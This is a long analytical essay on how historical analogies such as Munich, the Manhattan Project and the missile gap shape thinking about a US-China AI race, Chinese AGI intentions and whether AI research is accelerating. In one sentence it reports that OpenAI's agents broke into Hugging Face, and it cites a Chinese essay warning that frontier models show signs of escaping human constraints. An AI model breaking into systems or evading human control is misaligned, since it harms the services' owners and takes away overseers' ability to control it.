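| | | Iran is close to a nuclear bomb, and he bombs its nuclear sites | Vietnam War or Philippine–American War |
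| June 2024 | 1,469 | China threatens Taiwan again | Munich, or else his gut feeling or expert advice |

On average, a historical comparison made people 7.4 percentage points more likely to think the president had chosen the best strategy. They also became 7.8 points more likely to expect the policy to succeed and 5.8 points more likely to think its benefits outweighed its costs. The largest effect, 14.2 points, was on their view of the president as intelligent, competent and knowledgeable about history. Belief in a moral duty to act rose by 4.6 points, but only the Munich comparison had a clear effect on this belief. In the 2023 experiment the comparisons did not make people more likely to approve of the president overall or to support his re-election.

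The Iran comparisons had no clear effect on whether participants thought the president had chosen the best strategy. He cited Vietnam or the Philippines to explain why he had not tried to overthrow the Iranian government, which gave participants little reason to prefer the bombing he had chosen. Familiarity with the war he cited also made no clear difference, although more than half of the participants knew nothing about the Philippine–American War and fewer than 7 percent knew nothing about the Vietnam War.

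The effect in the 2023 experiment may be somewhat too large. The president in the comparison group told people that the situation was unprecedented and that "we have never faced a threat like this before", rather than just leaving history out. Participants who read about Munich also received a paragraph of relevant history, so they had more information as well as an analogy. The 2024 Taiwan experiment included a better comparison. In that experiment, the Munich analogy persuaded people more than the president's gut feeling did, but no more than advice from State and Defense department experts.

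None of the hypotheses Blair and colleagues registered in advance dealt with counter-arguments. In a real debate, an opponent would answer Munich with Iraq or Vietnam, and the experiments do not measure how much of the 7.4 points would remain. Actual speeches seem to have less effect. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) tested excerpts from speeches by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, who chose comparisons for each audience, such as Pearl Harbor for Americans and the Holocaust for Israelis. The excerpts stirred emotions in every country studied but increased support for helping Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little.

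These experiments all measure how well leaders persuade the public, not how leaders make up their own minds. They still raise a puzzle for the sceptics, because if expert advice persuades people as well as analogies do, a leader who only wants to sell a policy has no special reason to talk about history. Blair and colleagues suggest that leaders may use analogies because they find them helpful in making decisions, or because they wrongly believe that analogies are more persuasive.

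Ordinary people also choose their own analogies. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Americans argued over whether confronting Iraq would be more like the Second World War or Vietnam. Schuman and Rieger (1992), in *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, found that people's generation influenced which comparison they preferred, and that this preference was strongly related to their view of the war. But generation itself was only weakly related to that view. Perhaps many people picked the comparison that suited an opinion they already held. Or perhaps generation was only one of many influences on their choice of comparison, so little of its effect reached their opinion of the war.

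### How one analogy can do both jobs

Johnson's case suggests one way analogies can both shape a decision and justify it. He could have thought about Korea when choosing how many troops to send, then talked about Munich because it sounded better on television. Leaders can also use a single analogy for both, first to narrow the options and later to defend the result. They usually offer plenty of justification even when an analogy did shape the decision, so finding that justification does little to show whether the analogy shaped the decision or only justified it.

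An analogy that one person uses to justify a position can also shape another person's decisions. A lobbyist may describe AI as a race with China for commercial reasons, and a young congressional aide who hears this often enough may come to believe it and later draft a bill sincerely based on it. Transformer reports that many influential people in Washington now assume the race is a fact.

Speakers can also persuade themselves. A company head who has told Congress for years that regulation would help China has tied their reputation to the claim and has probably spent more time collecting evidence for it than against it. They may not know whether they believe the claim or are only using it to persuade others, as Schlesinger suggested about statesmen.

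### The records that would settle it

The most useful records on the export controls of October 2022 would be the option papers officials wrote beforehand. The Biden administration could have continued restricting individual Chinese companies, or kept the older aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in chips. A historian would want to know whether officials rejected these milder options because of lessons they drew from the Cold War or the atomic bomb, and whether anyone raised either comparison before the Commerce Department began drafting the rules.

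Under US law, the public can start requesting a president's records five years after the president leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030. Officials can withhold classified papers for much longer. Khong's book appeared 27 years after the decisions it explains.

Drafts of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 recommendation for an AGI Manhattan Project could show whether the analogy shaped the proposal. It did if members began with the Manhattan Project and worked out from it what to buy, but it only helped present the proposal if they had already agreed on multi-year contracts for AI companies and added the comparison later. Internal company messages, which sometimes become public in lawsuits, could show whether executives worry about China when they aren't addressing regulators.

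Chinese records will be harder to get. The Party publishes Xi's speeches selectively, sometimes years later, and does not release minutes of Politburo meetings. Outsiders have to infer motives from timing and the accounts of unnamed officials, as in the dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip.

In either country, the most convincing evidence that analogies shape decisions would be an official who changed position after a colleague showed that a comparison was wrong. Ball tried to persuade other advisers this way in 1964 and 1965, and the documents show that he failed. The advisers may have believed in the Korean analogy too firmly to give it up, or they may never have depended on it, and his failure is equally consistent with both explanations.

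## Is the other side running the same race?

Anyone who reasons from the Manhattan Project or the Cold War assumes that a rival is pursuing the same goal. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. The conclusion depends on that claim about China, yet many people in the AI industry who used it to defend American strategy first told Thompson that they were not China experts.

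American scientists and officials were wrong about a rival's programme in the 1940s and again in the 1950s. Both times the mistake led the United States to build weapons faster than it otherwise would have.

### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had good reason to fear a German bomb when he drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939.

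In June 1942 the German armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues what they could deliver. Speer concluded that an atomic bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. He reported to Hitler on 23 June, and Germany gave up any full-scale effort to build one. Six days earlier Roosevelt had approved a plan for the US Army to build factories for the bomb.

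The Allies learned of this slowly. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was small in scale. In November an American team following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos that winter because his reason for working there was gone. He is the only scientist there known to have done so. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first atomic bomb test.

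Einstein told the chemist Linus Pauling in 1954 that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though he thought the danger from Germany was some justification.

### The missile gap

In 1957 Eisenhower asked a committee of outside experts to study civil defence. They delivered their report on 7 November, a month after Sputnik. The Gaither Report, named after the committee's first chairman, warned that by 1959 Soviet intercontinental missiles might be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. It recommended $44 billion of extra spending over five years, and 600 American missiles instead of the planned 80. Politicians soon called the supposed Soviet lead the "missile gap".

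Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, started work in 1958 at RAND, a think tank that advised the Air Force. He read secret estimates there that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961. He was in his late twenties, and he did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he didn't expect to live long enough to collect.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". But the first Soviet model was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and he had chosen to wait for a better one. American spy satellites began returning pictures in August 1960. In September 1961 intelligence officials cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Ellsberg puts the true number at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

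The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* reports that officials sidelined dissenters in the Army and Navy who doubted the higher figures. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His administration learned within a year that the gap did not exist but still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, his defense secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have let the United States build a smaller arsenal. Ellsberg came to believe that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem and made their country less safe.

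### What two mistakes can prove

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, brought these cases together in 2022 as a warning about AI. He feared that well-meaning experts would one day see an "AGI gap" with China and call for a sprint to close it. He advised finding out first whether the other side was sprinting too. He also noted that secrecy had let both mistakes persist, since the people who could have corrected them either lacked the facts or could not publish them.

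Belfield's two cases do not show that most races are mistaken, because he chose them for the Americans' error and nobody has counted the races in which the rival really was racing. He acknowledges that rivals have also been underestimated, as with Stalin's crash programme. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, but three weeks later a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for that milestone.

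Even this case partly supports Belfield. Stalin ordered the programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and his scientists copied the design that Fuchs had passed them, so without the Manhattan Project there would have been no Soviet bomb by 1949. But American restraint might not have prevented the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken an American decision not to build one as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued its own work.

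Biological weapons give less reason to hope that restraint will be mutual. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating and secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. They had misjudged their rival, as Ellsberg had, but an American who assumed in 1975 that the Soviet Union had stopped would also have been wrong.

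It can also be reasonable to act on a belief that turns out to be wrong. The Bulletin article accepts that the physicists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. A Nazi monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the expense. The failure to reconsider in 1944, when the evidence had changed, is harder to defend. By then the project had its own momentum, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose.

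### The case that China wants something else

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, traces the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence to Americans. He has called it "the most dangerous fiction" because it could become true if enough people act on it. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He does not say that such a race is impossible, and he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader make its advantage permanent.

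Official Chinese documents mostly support him. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer points out. The five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious phrase about exploring "development paths" for general AI. Xi led a Politburo session on AI in April 2025, and its official title included an instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to a translation cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. China's planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about AGI, while China's leaders judge each one without that conclusion in mind.

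Beijing's actions are better evidence than its words, because a government could hide its real aim. A serious attempt at AGI would probably require the Chinese state to pool the country's computing power in one project, and it has not done so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including the proceeds of its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

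The low spending is ambiguous, however, because export controls would keep China spending less than the United States even if its leaders badly wanted superintelligence. The shortage of chips may also have shaped what Chinese researchers believe. Many of them expect AGI to come through robots that learn from the physical world, according to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. This is also the most practical approach for China, which has plenty of factories and too few chips. If the shortage did shape their views, those views could change when it ends.

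Germany also gave up trying to build an atomic bomb in 1942, for lack of time and resources. But German leaders did not know that the Americans were building one, whereas Chinese leaders can read about American data centres in the press.

### The case that China is racing

The strongest evidence that China is also racing to build AGI comes from its companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was committed to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. Moonshot has the same stated goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective in 2025.

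Some Chinese developers also talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea "very plain". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think in terms of superintelligence.

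State funding is harder to interpret. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) of financing over five years for companies across the AI industry. This is mostly credit for a whole supply chain, including robotics, and it fits a policy of wide adoption at least as well as a race to AGI. Soon afterwards, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. If the government saw AI only as a widely used technology like electricity, it would have less reason to worry about what its engineers might reveal.

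Chinese models are also very good. In a September 2026 article, the Chinese commentator Zhou Li describes an escalating "model contest" and a narrowing gap with the United States. Zhou reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models in one independent ranking, and that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came first in a test of finding software vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. High scores show that the developers are capable, but a company can want the best model for ordinary commercial reasons, so the scores are very weak evidence of the government's purpose.

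All three Chinese developers Zhou discusses publish their models' weights. This makes more sense as a way for a company in second place to win customers than as the behaviour of a country that expects the leader in AI to dominate everyone else, because American rivals can download and study the models. A developer that pulled ahead might stop publishing, so that would be a better warning sign than another high score.

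Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute thinks Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe, but he says they see themselves as "fast followers". They expect American companies to solve the hard safety and security problems, and then expect to build on the solutions. If he is right, the claim that China won't slow down needs qualifying. Chinese developers might not choose to slow down, but they would have less to follow if American companies did.

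### The warning in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on AI governance under the byline Qing Yuan. The author warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some Chinese readers took it that way.

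The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Much of the rest is about poor countries' lack of computing power, weak international rules, and unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The author wants AI to remain under human control but does not call for slower development. The essay recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive topics, such as disaster relief and public health.

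According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage in a shorter article, so the editors were at least comfortable with it.

The tone had been different two months earlier. When American AI researchers and executives warned of human extinction in September, Beijing dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering". That same week the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. His main worry was that deepfakes and influence campaigns would upset social stability, and he did not mention extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). The security of the political regime was among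 his six risks (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*).

*Qiushi* had already addressed the subject in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan wrote that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. The commentary partly blamed America's market-led approach and concluded that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers described.

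The essay supports two readings of China's aims. Officials who fear losing control of AI have a reason to want limits on it. But the author also treats an intelligence explosion as possible, and a government that believes this is closer to the American view of AI than one that expects AI to be another steam engine. A government has to believe very powerful AI is possible before it will either race to build it or agree not to.

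### How belief can create a race

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. The second country responds, and the first takes the response as proof of hostile intent. John Herz named the problem in 1950, and Robert Jervis showed in 1978 that it is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look the same. A large data centre can serve hospitals, the armed forces or a superintelligence project.

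A small example shows how much can depend on belief. The table gives invented scores for how well the United States would do in each situation. China's scores would be the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **The US races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose each government scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back alone. If the US government thinks the chance of China racing is *p*, holding back has an expected score of 4 − 3*p*, and racing has 3 − *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is below one half. Two governments that would both prefer restraint can end up racing because each thinks the other probably will. If a speech or a false intelligence report raises *p* from 40 to 60 percent, racing becomes the better choice for the US.

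If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would gain lasting dominance, then racing scores higher whatever China does. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about China's intentions no longer helps. People who fear that a hurried project would lose control of its AI would give racing alone a lower score. Much of the argument about China's intentions is therefore an argument about what the winner would get.

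The missile gap is an example of this process. After the United States publicly exposed Soviet weakness in October 1961 and continued its build-up, Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, partly to offset the American lead. His successors then built the large force that Americans had wrongly feared in 1957, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. They had other motives too, including a long-standing wish for equal status, so the American build-up was not the only cause.

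There are small signs of something similar in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, argues that a race is easy to win when only one side is running, but that running may prompt the other side to join.

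Supporters of racing reply that China would race whatever the United States did. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, they make this claim more often than they argue that an American project would be worthwhile even if it provoked a Chinese one. Evidence could in principle show whether China would race regardless.

### Telling a real race from a self-made one

| Evidence | If China would race anyway | If American actions are the cause | What has happened so far |
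|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Chinese efforts start before American moves | They follow American moves | The drive for self-reliance in chips came before the export controls, but no state AGI project is visible |
| **Computing power** | The state concentrates chips in one project | It does so only after an American step of the same kind | Companies still control their own |
| **Openness** | The best models and researchers disappear from view | They disappear as tension rises | Developers publish weights, but officials reportedly discourage travel to the US |
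| **Reply to restraint** | China speeds up or carries on | China slows down too | Nobody has tried it |

On this evidence, China has serious companies pursuing AGI and a government that wants to be strong in AI, but there is little sign of a state race to superintelligence. The lack of signs is itself some evidence against one. The chipmaking project in Shenzhen suggests that the state will run a secret crash programme when it has a single technical goal, but also that reporters can find out about one. A large AGI project would need buildings and power infrastructure that satellites can detect. But American intelligence expected the Soviet bomb four years later than it came, and a government could redirect computers it already had without building anything.

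How a rival responds to restraint would be the most informative evidence of whether it is racing, but that evidence is also the hardest to get. Nixon did end the American germ-weapons programme in 1969, but the treaty that followed had no provision for inspections, and Soviet officials did not believe him. If the United States slowed its AI development today and China carried on, that could mean China had always intended to race, or only that nobody in Beijing could check what was happening inside American data centres.

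## Would the first to reach advanced AI keep a decisive lead?

A government has much more reason to race if the winner would keep its lead. People who compare AI with the atomic bomb usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the rest. Those who compare it with electricity expect rivals to catch up soon and think the gains will go to the countries that use AI most widely, as in Ding's diffusion theory.

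A lead is decisive if rivals can no longer catch up or resist. That depends on how far ahead the leader is, how long it stays ahead, and whether it can turn better AI into power over other countries in that time. A country could be years ahead in AI and still be unable to coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

### The nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that some American officials had hoped using the bomb on Japan would also get them a better settlement in Europe. But Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe, rejected the Baruch Plan, and blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain that July, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb, and an airlift of food and coal defeated the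 blockade. Fear of the bomb may have kept Soviet fighters from shooting at the transport planes, but it didn't let Washington dictate terms.

One reason was that the Americans had few bombs. The historian David Rosenberg found that they had only thirteen in July 1947, none assembled. They had hundreds by the early 1950s, but by then the Soviet Union had some too. The threat was also hard to believe, since few Americans wanted to destroy the cities of a recent ally over who governed Poland.

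The US nuclear monopoly is only modest evidence about AI. A company can run as many copies of a finished model as its computers allow, so the leader would not spend years making the first dozen copies. Truman's restraint also shows only what one government chose to do, and a more ruthless one might have gained more from the same thirteen bombs.

### How fast the secrets leaked

The monopoly would probably have lasted longer without spies. Ord cites estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of a two-month-old British report on the bomb. American physicists saw the same work no earlier, because the head of the American programme had filed his copy away. In March 1943 Soviet physicists learned from spies that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, which they might otherwise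 not have known until August 1945.

Ord concludes that even an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A leader who planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would therefore have little time for the safety work.

Leaks were common even in wartime. The Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Secrecy also gave Soviet scientists a clue. In 1940 they guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing.

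Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, a public account of the bomb project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that officials thought the Soviets would get most of the information anyway, and wanted a clear line between what scientists could and couldn't discuss. A second version left out one sentence, about a problem that can stop a reactor from working. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised the problem was important.

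Hiroshima revealed the most useful secret about the atomic bomb, that it would work. Until then, any government that paid for a bomb project risked getting nothing for its money. When an AI company releases a model that can do something new, its rivals likewise learn that it can be done.

Ord concedes that only the Soviets spied this well, with the help of communist sympathisers in British and American laboratories. German and Japanese spies seem to have learned little. Even with some 10,000 pages of stolen material, the Soviets took four years, because they had to find uranium and build factories. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. Uranium that the Soviets found in defeated Germany brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

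### How far behind China is

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium ore. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that the American lead was "somewhere in the order of six months or so", which he attributed mostly to chips. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), he said that China makes only about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. At the same event, Ylli Bajraktari called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

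Others have tried to measure the gap with tests. The best Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between the two countries. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a broad index. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. On its own index, the research group Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), it put the gap for cybersecurity alone at six to seven months.

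Timing explains part of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle.

The choice of test makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar material, so the private tests probably measure the gap more accurately.

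Old tests also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024 on tests suited to models of its generation, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already moved on to o1, its first reasoning model.

These tests cover only publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Sullivan's six months needn't conflict with Raschka's three, because Sullivan was giving a rounded judgement of the whole contest. Even the largest of these figures is ten months, whereas the Soviet Union was 49 months behind with the atomic bomb.

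### Is the leader speeding up?

A short lead could still grow if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The best evidence that this is happening comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

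METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

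One reason for caution is that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Another is that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the acceleration is clear only in data that includes unreleased models. Someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

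If the doubling is real, Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates by how much:

1. Models improve through more training compute as well as better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, researchers must be finding better algorithms two to three times as fast.
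2. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying the researchers' labour by four to nine.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the figure to about ten.

Anthropic's staff say their internal models make them work about twelve times as fast. Cotra warns that all of this is very uncertain, but argues that if each better model speeds up work on the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

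Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month before METR's assessment, said that Google DeepMind's own progress had not sped up significantly. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

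Both findings could be true, because faster coding helps less if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. DeepMind's view may also be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International.

### What a doubled pace does to a six-month lead

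Suppose the American leader is six months ahead today and both sides have been improving at the same steady pace. Call the progress that either side used to make in a month an "old month". If the leader now moves at *g* times the old pace while the rival carries on as before, then after *t* months

*lead = 6 + (g − 1)t*

If both advance at the same pace, *g* is 1 and the lead stays at six months of progress at the old pace. If the leader's pace doubles for a year while the follower's stays the same, the lead grows to 6 + 12 = 18 of those months.

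| What happens over the year | Lead in old months | Time since the leader passed the rival's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Both advance equally | 6 | 6 months |
| The leader alone moves at 1.4 times the old pace | 10.8 | 7.7 months |
| The leader alone doubles its pace | 18 | 9 months |
| The leader doubles its pace, and the rival does too after six months | 12 | 6 months |

Raschka's method measures the lag shown in the last column. If only the leader doubled its pace, the method would show a nine-month lag at the end of the year, but the rival would need eighteen months at its own pace to reach the leader's position at that point. Measured lags therefore understate a growing lead.

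The last row is the expected result if the speed-up comes from the AI itself. After six months, the rival has AI as good as the leader had at the start, gets the same help from it, and follows the same path. The gap in ability doubles, but the rival stays six months behind. To follow that path, the rival also needs enough chips to use its AI for research, which is a good reason to expect export controls to matter more if AI research speeds up.

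The calculation assumes that progress can be measured on a single scale. It leaves out theft, which would shrink the lead, and sabotage of the kind that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts. It also leaves out compounding. If the pace of progress kept rising, the gap in ability would grow much faster than the table shows.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on METR's finding. Suppose Chinese developers were three months behind in October 2025, in line with an earlier average from Epoch AI, and Anthropic then doubled its pace while they did not. Raschka should have found a lag of about eight and a half months by early December 2026, but he found three. Chinese developers may have sped up as well, Anthropic may be keeping its gains in unreleased models, or METR's estimate may be too high.

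### Turning a lead into power

Even an eighteen-month lead might not be much use against China, which has hundreds of nuclear weapons, unlike the Soviet Union in 1945, which had none. An American lead would be decisive only if it let the United States destroy, disable or defend against those weapons. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such plans, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

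Sceptics also point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A missile defence would take years to build with today's factories, and by then a rival only six months behind would have AI good enough to help it respond. Cyberattacks are the most worrying exception, because software needs no factory. A leader who could break into a rival's command systems might be able to exploit even a short lead. A government that feared this might also be quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

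### Evidence that would favour each comparison

The bomb comparison would be more convincing if China's lag grew past a year on private tests, or if one company's speed-up failed to spread to its competitors. It would be more convincing still if AI took a major weapon from design to deployment in a few months, because a lead of that length would then be long enough to use.

Each Chinese model released only three or four months behind the American leaders supports the comparison between AI and electricity. The comparison would be stronger still if companies and armies with the second-best models did about as well as those with the best.

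The most useful evidence would be test scores for unreleased models in both countries, since a growing lead would show up there first. METR has studied such data at one American company but could publish only part of what it learned. There is no comparable public assessment of a Chinese developer.

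## When historical analogies mislead leaders and when they inform them

Governments have to make AI policy before anyone knows whether a lead in AI would last, and many officials will rely on a historical comparison. Psychologists have studied this kind of reasoning in experiments, where they can change one detail and see what difference it makes, though the participants have little at stake. Political scientists have studied how leaders reasoned in crises with real stakes, but they can't rerun a decision with a different analogy to see whether the outcome changes.

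### Useful comparisons that people miss

In the best-known experiments on the subject, Gick and Holyoak gave students a medical puzzle (*Analogical Problem Solving*, 1980). A doctor cannot operate on a stomach tumour but has rays that can destroy it. At full strength the rays also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and at low strength they do nothing to the tumour. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

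Some students had first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will blow up any large force, so he splits his army into small groups that converge on the fortress along different roads. Anyone who sees that the medical puzzle is similar can solve it the same way.

In one experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story along with two irrelevant stories and then tried the puzzle. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might give a hint, and 11 of the 12 found the solution. Only 3 of the 15 who were not told this found it, and probably just one of those 3 had used the story. Both groups remembered the story equally well, but most of the students who were not told about the hint did not think of using it.

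People do better when they have fewer stories to choose from. In a follow-up without the irrelevant stories, about four in ten students solved the puzzle unprompted. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the usual pattern as roughly 10 percent solving the puzzle with no story, 30 percent with one, and a further 50 percent after a hint. Bauernschmidt's later thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that the hint made a large difference.

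Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that people are much less likely to notice a similarity between two cases when they come from different fields and look different. A politician who hears about DeepSeek will therefore think of Sputnik, which it resembles on the surface. Japan's success in memory chips in the 1980s may be more similar in its causes, since a follower also undercut the American leaders on price, but people mention it far less often.

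Gick and Holyoak also found that a good analogy leads people to propose fewer other ideas. Students who used the fortress story as a hint proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 for students who had no story. This does little harm if the analogy is right. In another experiment, students first made up their own plans for the general, and 24 of the 45 suggested sending small groups down a single road one after another. Ten of those 24 later suggested giving the rays in instalments, which cannot work because the healthy tissue would suffer as much as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 did so. The students were told to write down every idea, including ones they later rejected, so they may not have believed in the instalment plan.

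These experiments used one puzzle and a few stories, and later researchers have disputed how far the results apply elsewhere. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) cites research showing that when people make up their own analogies to support a political view, they usually pick ones with similar causes. So people can recognise causal likeness when they look for it, but they are worse at recalling a distant case they were not looking for.

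### Irrelevant likenesses

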